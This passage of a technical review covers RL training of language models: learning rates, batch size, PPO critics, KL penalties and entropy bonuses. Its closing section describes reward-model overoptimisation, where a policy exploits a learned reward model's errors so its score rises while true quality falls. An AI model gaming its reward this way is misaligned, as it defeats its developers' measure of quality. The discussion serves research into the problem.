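The learning rate matters especially when training on stale data. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and refreshed the generator's weights every S updates. The gap between the generator's and the trainer's weights is the sum of all updates since the last refresh, so it depends on both the number of updates and their size. In their sweeps, the highest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/S, so doubling the refresh interval roughly halved it.

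Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse grew roughly as 1/η, so halving the learning rate made a run last about twice as long. Results from further experiments on Qwen3-8B were consistent with this. A lower rate can therefore make a recipe stable, or it can just delay the collapse until after the experiment ends. Song and colleagues warn that a longer period of rising reward doesn't show that the problem has gone away.

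Those experiments used plain GRPO without corrections for staleness, so the limits they found may not apply to CISPO or PipelineRL, and ScaleRL did stay stable for 100,000 GPU-hours with a larger batch. But the finding that lags of 4 and 8 steps work equally well comes from a single small learning rate, and at a higher rate the longer lag could fail first. The DAPO recipe's low ceiling may likewise be specific to the learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Repeating the first round with a separate learning-rate sweep for each loss, and running the best settings well past 4,000 GPU-hours, would show how much of the gap is due to the loss function.

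## Learning rate and batch size in reinforcement learning of language models

Khatri and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every batch size. The fitted ceiling was 0.610 with 768 rollouts per update and 0.645 with 2,048. But a larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate, so their comparison changed both the batch size and how well the rate suited it. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised the rate along with the batch size and found that models learned about equally fast per rollout over a wide range of batch sizes. Their runs were far shorter than those of Khatri and colleagues, so both results may be right.

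### Why the best rate depends on the batch

Each rollout gives a noisy estimate of the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters. Let g be the true gradient and V the variance of one rollout's estimate, summed over all parameters. Averaging b independent rollouts cuts the variance to V/b, so the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√b. The noise scale, ν = V/|g|², is the batch size at which the noise is about as large as the true gradient.

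Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of how large that gradient usually is. When b is far below ν, the usual size is nearly all noise and shrinks as 1/√b. After the division, the useful part of a step is therefore proportional to η√b, where η is the learning rate. A budget of N rollouts pays for N/b updates, so the total useful movement is proportional to

$$\frac{N}{b}\cdot\eta\sqrt{b}=\frac{N\eta}{\sqrt b}$$

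This is the same for every batch size if the rate follows the square-root rule,

$$\eta(b)=\eta_0\sqrt{b/b_0}$$

where η₀ is a rate that already works well at batch size b₀. The rule also preserves the random part of the movement. Each update adds a random displacement of about η, and over N/b updates the squared displacements add up to Nη²/b, which is again constant. Plain gradient descent doesn't rescale the gradient, and the same argument then makes the best rate proportional to b.

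Once b is well above ν, the usual size of the gradient is mostly signal, and a larger batch no longer makes the useful part of a step longer. Extra rollouts then buy very little. Li and colleagues describe this with a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. If K is the number of updates a run needs to reach a given score and N the number of rollouts, then

$$K(b)=K_{\min}\left(1+\frac{b_{\mathrm{crit}}}{b}\right),\qquad N(b)=b\,K(b)=K_{\min}\,(b+b_{\mathrm{crit}})$$

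where K_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch. At the critical batch size, b_crit, a run needs twice that many updates, and twice as many rollouts as a run with a tiny batch. Far below b_crit, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates at almost no cost in rollouts. Far above it, doubling the batch nearly doubles the rollouts and saves hardly any updates.

### Matching curves after retuning

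Li and colleagues at Tencent used GRPO to train a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model on 4,853 mathematics problems. The model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Each update used between 64 and 4,096 prompts with 8 rollouts per prompt. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the number of prompts, setting it to 10⁻⁶ at 128 prompts. They measured the pass rate on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 32 answers per problem.

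The curves for 64 to 1,024 prompts nearly coincided when plotted against the number of rollouts, while those for 2,048 and 4,096 prompts fell behind. The table shows what each run needed to reach a pass rate of about 77% on the same hardware. It counts only rollouts from groups with both right and wrong answers.

| Prompts | Rollouts per update | Learning rate, × 10⁻⁶ | Updates | Rollouts used | Hours |
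|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 2 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 4 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 256, rate not raised | 2,048 | 1 | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

Increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 prompts cut the time by 29% with the same number of rollouts. The saving comes from faster generation, because a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to produce the next token and can use one read for all the answers in progress. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts made collecting the rollouts take only 1.53 times as long, though the update took 2.06 times as long. A larger batch saves time as long as it increases throughput by a larger factor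 than it increases the number of rollouts needed.

The run in the last row used twice the batch size with the same learning rate. Throughput still rose by 17%, but the run needed 67% more rollouts and took 42% longer than the run with 128 prompts.

These figures are coarse because Li and colleagues tested the models only periodically. The run with the fixed rate passed 77% between 90 and 100 updates, so the overhead is between 50% and 67%. The retuned run with 256 prompts was at 76.7% after 60 updates and passed the target by 80. If the true figure is near 80, that run saved no time. The runs with 512 and 1,024 prompts had passed the target at the updates shown, though the 1,024-prompt run was only just above it, at 77.2%.

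The gradients give a rough estimate of the batch size at which the curves should separate. The squared length of a batch gradient is on average proportional to 1 + ν/b, where ν is the noise scale. The median length fell by a factor of 0.823 between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts, which implies a noise scale of about 30,000 rollouts. This value also predicts that the length falls as b to the power −0.46 over the smaller batches, close to the −0.468 that Li and colleagues measured. With b_crit = 30,000, the formula for N predicts that a run needs 23% more rollouts at 1,024 prompts than at 128, 50% more at 2,048 and about twice as many at 4,096. The 23% increase would be about 28,000 rollouts, which the tests could have missed because they were 41,000 rollouts apart. The larger batches may therefore have started to waste rollouts before 1,024 prompts.

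Adam's running averages also have little time to settle in only 6 to 15 updates. Li and colleagues retuned only the learning rate, and they acknowledge that the largest batches may have performed worse because other settings needed adjusting too.

They repeated the sweep with PPO on one of Tencent's own models. The curves coincided from 256 to 2,048 rollouts per update but diverged at 4,096, a lower limit than with GRPO. The model, data and method all differed, so the lower limit can't be attributed to PPO alone.

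The *IsoCompute Playbook* compared the square-root rule with a constant learning rate and a linear rule. A grid search on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found a best rate of 10⁻⁶ for a batch of 1,024 rollouts. The researchers then raised the batch to 8,192 rollouts and tried 10⁻⁶ again, 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ from the square-root rule, and 8 × 10⁻⁶ from the linear rule. The model learned faster at the square-root rate than at the constant one, and training was unstable at the linear rate. This is good support for the square-root rule as a starting point, but the researchers tested it at only one larger batch size, and the whole increase came from sampling 64 rollouts per problem instead of 8.

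### A larger batch and a higher ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted sigmoids to runs with three batch sizes, all with a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷:

| Batch size | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 768 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |

In one place they describe the largest batch as 2,048 prompts, but they almost certainly mean 2,048 rollouts. They say elsewhere that it is 2.5 times larger than the usual batch, which was 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. A batch of 2,048 prompts would be more than 40 times larger.

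The ceilings for 512 and 768 rollouts are indistinguishable, so the evidence that batch size affects the ceiling comes from one long run with 2,048. That run's ceiling differs by 0.035, which is more than the 0.02 margin. Three other runs used the usual total batch but divided it differently between prompts and rollouts. Their ceilings were 0.585 to 0.595, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the difference.

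The fitted values show how long a team would have to wait for the larger batch to pay off. Assuming that both runs start from a pass rate of 0.35, the curves give:

| GPU-hours | 768 rollouts | 2,048 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.533 | 0.395 |
| 8,000 | 0.584 | 0.460 |
| 16,000 | 0.603 | 0.544 |
| 32,000 | 0.608 | 0.604 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.624 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.638 |

At 8,000 GPU-hours the larger batch is 12 points behind, and it pulls ahead only after about 34,000. This crossing point is sensitive to the assumptions. It moves to about 30,000 GPU-hours if the starting pass rate is 0.40, to 45,000 if it is 0.20, and to about 60,000 if the true ceiling for 768 rollouts is 0.02 higher.

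This pattern applies to held-out problems from the training collection. On other benchmarks, Khatri and colleagues report that the run with 2,048 rollouts did much better at every stage. They also report that small-batch runs stopped improving early on those benchmarks while their scores on the held-out problems kept rising. A team that cares mostly about transfer might therefore prefer the larger batch much sooner.

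### Rate, axis or horizon

Under the square-root rule, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a batch of 768 rollouts becomes 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for a batch of 2,048. Khatri and colleagues mention no such adjustment. The rule also implies that a run with batches of 2,048 rollouts at 5 × 10⁻⁷ should learn as much per rollout as a run with batches of 768 at 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If so, the batch-size comparison is effectively a comparison of two learning rates, and the run with the lower effective rate reached the higher ceiling.

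That would explain at least part of the slow start. The total useful movement is proportional to Nη/√b, so at a fixed rate the larger batch needs about 1.6 times as many rollouts to get equally far. It could also explain the higher ceiling, because a lower rate produces less random movement. Near a plateau the true gradient is small and noise makes up most of each step, so a run whose steps are too long may undo its gains as fast as it makes them. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) saw the noise scale rise sharply at this stage when they trained agents on a simple simulated control task.

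Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, give a more exact version of this argument. For a single prompt with success rate J, they show that an update of length η changes the log-odds of success by an amount that satisfies

$$\left|\,\Delta\log\frac{J}{1-J}-\eta\mu\,\right|\le\kappa\eta^2$$

Here μ measures how well the update points away from failed answers and towards successful ones, and κ is a constant that depends on the size of the model's gradients and how quickly they change. While η is below μ/κ, the success rate is certain to rise. Above that value, the error term can cancel or reverse the gain. If μ shrinks during training and η stays the same, the success rate can stall below 100%. A larger batch gives a more accurate direction and so a larger μ, which would let the run get further before it stalls. The theory gives no value of μ/κ for a real model, so it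 can't show whether a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ was high enough to cause a stall.

Pretraining experiments also suggest that retuning the learning rate could remove the effect of batch size. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate grew as batch size to the power 0.56. With the best rate for each batch size, the final loss differed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and one million tokens, and by at most 0.004 at two million. This result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the training data changes as the model does, unlike a pretraining corpus.

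The choice of horizontal axis also matters for the slow start. In GPU-hours, the midpoint comes 4.3 times later for 2,048 rollouts than for 768, compared with the factor of 1.6 expected from the rate. The long run made 7,400 updates in 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 24 GPU-seconds per rollout. The runs with 768 rollouts made roughly their first 1,000 updates in 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 7 GPU-seconds per rollout. At those averages, the midpoints fall at 1.3 million rollouts for the small batch and 1.7 million for the large one, a factor of 1.3. However, rollouts probably took less GPU time early in the long run than late in it. If they took 7 GPU-seconds each at first, the factor is again 4.3. The true factor is somewhere between 1.3 and 4.3, a range that includes the expected 1.6.

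The larger batch may have raised the ceiling partly by letting the model learn to reason at greater length. Khatri and colleagues noticed that answers were longer on average in the run with 2,048 rollouts. Their run with a higher token limit and the usual batch size had the same fitted ceiling as that run and almost the same midpoint. Changing the axis can't explain the higher ceiling, because the fitted curve puts the long run at about 0.64 by its end, already above 0.610.

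Li and colleagues would have missed such an effect because their measurements stopped too early. At the long run's average compute per update, the two curves cross after about 2,500 updates, or 5 million rollouts, while their measurements end before 300,000 rollouts. Their matching curves show that batch size hardly affects early learning once the learning rate is right, but they do not show where the curves would level off.

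A longer run may also change the best learning rate. In pretraining, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the best rate falls as training data grows at a fixed batch size, and rises with larger batches. If reinforcement learning behaves the same way, a constant rate that suits a run of 4,000 GPU-hours would be too high for one of 100,000, though a larger batch would partly offset this.

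The *IsoCompute Playbook* used the square-root rule in all its experiments, and the best total batch still grew with the compute budget. This suggests that retuning the learning rate would not remove the whole advantage of large batches. But most of the growth came from more rollouts per problem. On easy problems, varying the number of problems per batch changed the final reward by only about 2%.

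### Learning-rate sweeps

Training every run in a sweep until it levels off would show directly whether the learning rate changes the performance ceiling. Few published sweeps for language models train for nearly that long, and many stop at around 100 updates.

In short sweeps, the best learning rate depends on when the run ends. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared three rates on school mathematics with a model of about a billion parameters, for 80 updates each. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy reached 0.478 by update 30 and then fell to 0.372. At 10⁻⁵ it ended at 0.526, and at 3 × 10⁻⁶ it ended at 0.454 and was still rising. The highest rate was clearly the worst by the end, but 80 updates are too few to show whether the lowest would eventually have overtaken the middle one. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) similarly chose its GRPO rate at update 100, where 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶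 were about equal and 4 × 10⁻⁶ was worse.

The most careful comparison is in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), which trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with 24 random seeds. Doubling the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, the same gain as the new method being tested. Plain GRPO at the higher rate led the new method by 1.5 points over the first half of the training budget, but the two were level by the end. The higher rate seems to speed up early learning more than it raises the accuracy the model can eventually reach, although GRPO at the doubled rate was still ahead of GRPO at the original rate when training ended.

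Other sweeps show that the best learning rate in one setting is a poor guide to the best rate in another. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) tested 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ on two Qwen3 models. The lower rate was slightly better for the 1.7-billion-parameter model (16.5% against 15.9%), while the higher rate was better for the 4-billion-parameter model (24.4% against 20.2%). With the loss averaged over tokens instead, the larger model's gap shrank to half a percentage point.

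In *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), no learning rate improved a web-browsing agent that had already learned its tasks from examples. Success stayed flat at low rates and fell 49 points, to zero, at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Adding learning-rate warmup and decay prevented the collapse but brought no reliable gain.

A sweep can also show that the learning rate did not cause a performance gap. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that GRPO with the usual clipping range did worse than a similar method with a much wider one. Narrow clipping shrinks updates, so a low learning rate could have caused the gap, but raising the rate across three values between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ didn't close it. This makes it slightly less likely that the learning rate alone explains the low ceiling of the DAPO loss in the first-round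 comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, though the model here was much smaller and the task easier.

### A run that would decide it

Two new runs would separate the effect of batch size from that of the learning rate. Each would use one of the batch sizes from Khatri and colleagues with the rate that the square-root rule pairs with the other run:

| Batch size | Learning rate | Ceiling if only η/√b matters | Ceiling if only batch size matters |
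|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (existing run) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 768 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.645 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 (existing run) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.610 | 0.645 |

The run with 768 rollouts at the lower learning rate is the better one to do first. If it is only 1.6 times slower than the existing run, it would reach its midpoint at about 4,200 GPU-hours, and 20,000 GPU-hours would be enough to measure its ceiling. If it is as slow as the run with 2,048 rollouts, it would need 35,000 to 50,000. Recording rollouts, updates and answer lengths along with GPU-hours would let others redraw the curves on any axis and check whether longer answers account for the gain.

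A test that needs less compute would start from a saved checkpoint of the small-batch run after it has levelled off near 0.61. The team would continue training from it once with the learning rate unchanged and once with the learning rate cut to 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. If the pass rate climbs only after the cut, the plateau came at least partly from steps that were too long. If the pass rate stays flat even after the cut, the result would be harder to interpret, because the earlier training may have made the model's answers too uniform to improve.

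### How a value model changes the useful batch range

PPO's second network, the critic or value model, predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. If the prediction rises after a token, that token gets credit even when the answer as a whole fails. These predictions reduce noise in the gradient, but they contain errors that averaging over more rollouts doesn't remove.

Wei and colleagues express this trade-off as the expected cosine between a batch gradient and the true one, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

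$$\text{expected cosine}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/b}}$$

The alignment c is the cosine similarity to the true gradient that an unlimited batch would reach. A critic lowers ν, which helps at small b, but its errors can also lower c, and that limits the cosine at every b. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000, and PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 2,000. PPO's gradient estimate is then closer in direction to the true gradient for batches up to about 6,500 rollouts, and GRPO's is closer for larger batches. If a worse critic lowers PPO's c to 0.8, the crossover falls to about 1,600 rollouts.

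They compared the methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning mathematics, with three seeds per setting. The table below includes two versions of PPO that relied on the critic to different degrees. At the start of a long answer, the actual outcome has almost no weight in the heavy version and a weight of 14% in the moderate one. The scores are average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent:

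| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, moderate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 |
| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 |

With small batches, both versions of PPO beat GRPO. At 1,024 rollouts, GRPO matches the moderate version and beats the heavy one, as the formula would predict for a critic with large errors.

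GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on longer tasks. Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns. With 512 rollouts per update, GRPO scored 32.9% and PPO with moderate reliance on the critic scored 37.5%. PPO with lighter reliance, which gives the actual outcome a weight of 51% at the start of a long answer, scored 38.8%. With 2,048 rollouts, all three scored within 0.6 points of each other. This fits their measurements on simulated control tasks, where the noise scale grew with episode length, but the terminal comparison had only one training run per setting.

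The critic also takes compute to train. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. That estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours spent preparing the critic, which all the PPO runs shared, but even a single PPO run that included all 50 would use less than half as much compute as GRPO. With 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO using 18 to 29% less compute.

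Wei and colleagues kept the model's learning rate at 10⁻⁶ for every batch size. If that rate suits 1,024 rollouts, the square-root rule gives about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for a batch of 4, one-sixteenth as high. Too high a rate does the most harm when the gradient is noisy, so it probably hurt GRPO more than PPO at small batches and made PPO's critic look more useful than it would after retuning the rate. Both methods did get the same number of rollouts at each batch size, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

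Comparing scores down each column is less informative because every mathematics run made 800 updates, so the run with 4,096 rollouts per update used 1,024 times as much data as the run with 4. The rising scores therefore reflect both larger batches and more data. The gap between the two versions of PPO at 4,096 rollouts may mean that relying heavily on a critic lowers the ceiling, but none of these runs was long enough to measure it.

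## KL penalties and entropy bonuses

Khatri and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their fitted ceilings can't show what the penalty does. For a reward of 0 or 1, a short calculation shows that the penalty changes the ceiling only slightly at the coefficients most reasoning runs use. The performance losses that some experiments report at small β therefore need another explanation. Learned reward models are a separate case, because optimising more against them can make the answers worse.

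### The ceiling under a penalty

Take one prompt, and let $p_0$ be the base model's pass rate on it. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, measured over whole answers. The best policy is then a reweighted copy of the base model,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With a 0/1 reward, every correct answer gains the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$ and every wrong answer keeps a factor of 1. The odds of success therefore become

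$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The logarithm of the odds can rise by 1/β and no further. This gives the following ceilings:

| Base pass rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One in a million | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The ceiling A for a whole test set is an average over prompts, so a small β lowers it only through prompts that the base model almost never solves. The ceiling for a prompt drops to one half when $p_0$ is about $e^{-1/\beta}$, which is one in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and one in 72 billion at the *DeepSeekMath* value of 0.04. At a success rate of one in 22,000, a run that samples 16 answers in each of ten passes has less than a 1% chance of producing even one success. The lack of successes therefore usually stops learning on such a prompt before the penalty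 does. The penalty matters for that prompt only if training on other prompts first makes it solvable.

The calculation assumes that the reference never changes, that training continues until it reaches the optimum, and that the model can adjust each prompt's answers independently. It also assumes that the update follows the gradient of this KL divergence, which isn't quite true of GRPO. The average of GRPO's drift term $D_{i,t}$ equals the divergence of the trained model from the reference. But differentiating that term on fixed samples gives the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, of the reference from the trained model. For a one-token answer and undivided advantages, the update then comes to rest where

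$$p(1-p)=\beta\,(p-p_0)$$

which puts the ceiling near 1 − β when β is small. At β = 0.04 that is 0.96 to 0.97 for both the easiest and the hardest rows of the table. The cost is small and falls on all prompts instead of only the rarest successes.

### Dividing advantages by their spread

The original GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a large group. That is never more than one half, so the division at least doubles the reward's weight against the penalty. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out where repeated updates of this kind settle if each one fully solves the penalised problem. Leaving out a small stabilising constant, the resting point satisfies

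$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards raises the ceiling on the pass rate. From a starting pass rate of 0.2, the ceiling rises from 0.40 to 0.68 at β = 1, and from 0.65 to almost 1 at β = 0.5. As the pass rate p approaches 1, the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, so the penalty weakens relative to the advantage just when it would otherwise limit further gains. At β = 0.1, even a base rate of one in a million leads to a ceiling of almost 1. This last result assumes that the pass rate is known exactly. At that base rate, a group of 16 answers would almost always contain no successes, leaving no advantage to divide.

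Mroueh also trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. The pass rate rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the data. The formula puts the ceiling near 1 for any prompt the base model solves even occasionally, so the penalty can't have stopped this run at 37.5%. The pass rate rose quickly to 1 on some prompts and oscillated on others. It barely changed on prompts with no successes at the start. The analysis leaves out clipping, and Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors.

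### Why a small penalty can still slow learning

The same calculation gives how much the penalty slows training. If the log-odds of success have risen by Δ since the start, the penalty cancels a fraction βΔ of the reward gradient. Raising the pass rate from 0.2 to 0.9 means Δ = 3.6, so by the end the penalty cancels 14% of the gradient with β = 0.04 and 0.4% with β = 0.001.

Those figures assume that the model changes only what it must. Moving from 0.2 to 0.9 requires a divergence of only 1.1 nats per answer, but real training also changes wording, length and style, and the penalty applies to all of these changes. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, an average drift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 500 nats. At β = 0.001 the penalty is then 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. GRPO's averaging over tokens doesn't remove this problem, because it scales down the reward term and the penalty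 together. A penalty that is negligible by the minimum-divergence calculation may therefore seriously hinder training late in a run with long answers.

### Runs with and without the penalty

Removing a KL penalty with β = 0.001 made almost no difference in a short run. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 500 steps with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without the penalty, GRPO's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.4% to 54.0%. Accuracy also rose by 0.2 points for a version that rewards short answers, but fell by 0.8 points when the reward included the paper's own measure of how closely an answer fits its question. The paper reports only one run per setting, so changes this small in both directions are hard to tell from noise.

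Larger coefficients can substantially lower scores. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with β = 0.05 and a rule-based reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.2% with the penalty and 52.1% without it, averaged over three seeds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% with the penalty and 72.9% without it. The smaller model started at 3%, and the formula still allows a pass rate of almost 1 from that starting point, so its eight-point loss probably reflects slower learning or a penalty on drift irrelevant to the task. The researchers hadn't tuned β for this task, and a smaller value might have removed most of the loss.

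The result that looks most like a ceiling comes from Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers found that the KL penalty pulled a 7-billion-parameter model back towards the reference until the divergence was close to zero. The model's AIME 2024 score then levelled off after little improvement, and they dropped the penalty. The starting model had already learned to write long chains of reasoning, so the penalty summed over many tokens could explain the plateau.

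The *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the effect of combining a KL penalty with an entropy bonus depends on how often the base model solves the prompts. Using both gave the highest reward on prompts it often solved, but destabilised training on prompts it rarely solved, where removing both gave a higher reward. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of prompts was also most stable without them.

Groups with no reward signal explain part of this. At a pass rate of 0.02, 72% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no success, so only the penalty and the bonus update the model in those groups. The *IsoCompute Playbook* tried dropping both terms for such groups, which reduced the instability but still gave a lower reward than removing them from every group. Another reason it gives is that updates push hard towards the few successes, which can make entropy and answer length rise uncontrollably when a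 bonus is present. Because the study generally used the penalty and the bonus together, its comparison of easy and hard prompts doesn't show how much each contributes.

A strong penalty also makes rare behaviour harder to discover. In the text puzzles of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, runs with a strong penalty needed about 1.5 times as many successful groups. This shifts the learning curve to the right, so some runs never learn the behaviour within a fixed budget.

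Some developers of large models omit the KL penalty, and others keep it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO (a version of GRPO without the division by spread) and Xiaomi's MiMo among the projects that left it out, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it and still improved substantially. In the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, the penalty held back the growth of answer length. Ackermann and colleagues report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also omitted the penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it. These projects show that reinforcement learning can work well without the penalty, but they differ in too many other ways for their final scores to isolate its effect.

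No published study seems to have fitted A and B at several values of β. A direct test would train with a stable recipe such as ScaleRL for 16,000 GPU-hours, with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and record the divergence over whole answers. If only the calculation above matters, the four fitted ceilings should agree to within a few hundredths. If drift is the main problem, the runs with the longest answers should flatten first.

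### Moving the reference

A recipe can keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. Each replacement lets the log-odds of passing rise by another 1/β, so k rounds of full training with coefficient β have the same optimum as one round with coefficient β/k. At β = 0.5, a prompt's pass rate that starts at 0.01 can reach at most 0.07 after one round, 0.36 after two and 0.80 after three.

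*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used this method for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with β = 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. At that coefficient the calculated ceiling is already close to 1 with the original reference, so there was probably little need to raise it by replacing the reference. Each replacement does remove the penalty that has built up as the policy drifts. Liu and colleagues proposed resets for long reasoning runs in 2025 for the same reason, because after enough steps the penalty had grown large compared with the reward. They reset the reference when the reward stopped improving.

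With a moving reference, the penalty limits how fast the model changes more than how far it can go. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the penalty this way while rewarding shorter reasoning, because a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) combines resets with a penalty while training a model to reason in another language. Performance dropped substantially when both were removed together, so either could be responsible.

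### Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus is also a KL penalty, but with a very poor reference. If a vocabulary has V tokens, the entropy H of the next-token distribution is

$$H(\pi)=\log V-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

so rewarding entropy charges the model for moving away from uniformly random text. Under full optimisation even a small coefficient would be ruinous. With 150,000 possible tokens, a random answer of 1,000 tokens has an entropy of about 11,900 nats. A coefficient of 0.0005 would pay about 6 for it, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

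Training usually stays far from that optimum, because a confident model gains little entropy from a small change. But once the distribution starts to spread, the bonus can have a stronger effect as entropy rises. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes runs with coefficients of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. In all four, entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed. Two other runs, both with a coefficient of 0.001, behaved differently on different training data, so a value tuned on one dataset may fail on another. The developers then adjusted the coefficient during training to keep entropy above a target.

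Better entropy control can shorten a model's answers without improving its accuracy. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a constant entropy coefficient let entropy rise sharply midway through training, and the model began to repeat its reasoning. An adaptive coefficient prevented this and made answers much shorter, with about the same test accuracy. Shorter answers shift the whole curve left when it is plotted against GPU-hours, so the adaptive version would look more efficient even if it learned no more from each update.

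Entropy can also fall too low during training. According to work cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), raising the sampling temperature only postpones the decline. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that the link between the two varies greatly from task to task. Falling entropy is therefore weak evidence that a run is near its ceiling. The paper traces the entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and gives those tokens adjustable weights instead of adding an entropy bonus.

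### Learned reward models

For tasks such as summarisation, no program can check the answer, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model. The score is only a proxy for quality. Beyond some point, the language model exploits the proxy's errors, and its true quality falls while the score keeps rising.

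Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a synthetic set-up in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-k\log d)$$

where a and k are fitted constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/k-1}$. The gold reward returns to its starting value at a d that is e times larger, or about 7.4 times the divergence. If quality peaks at 25 nats, for example, all the gain has gone by 185. A sigmoid can't describe this curve, and a ceiling fitted to the proxy's score would overstate the quality that the run can deliver.

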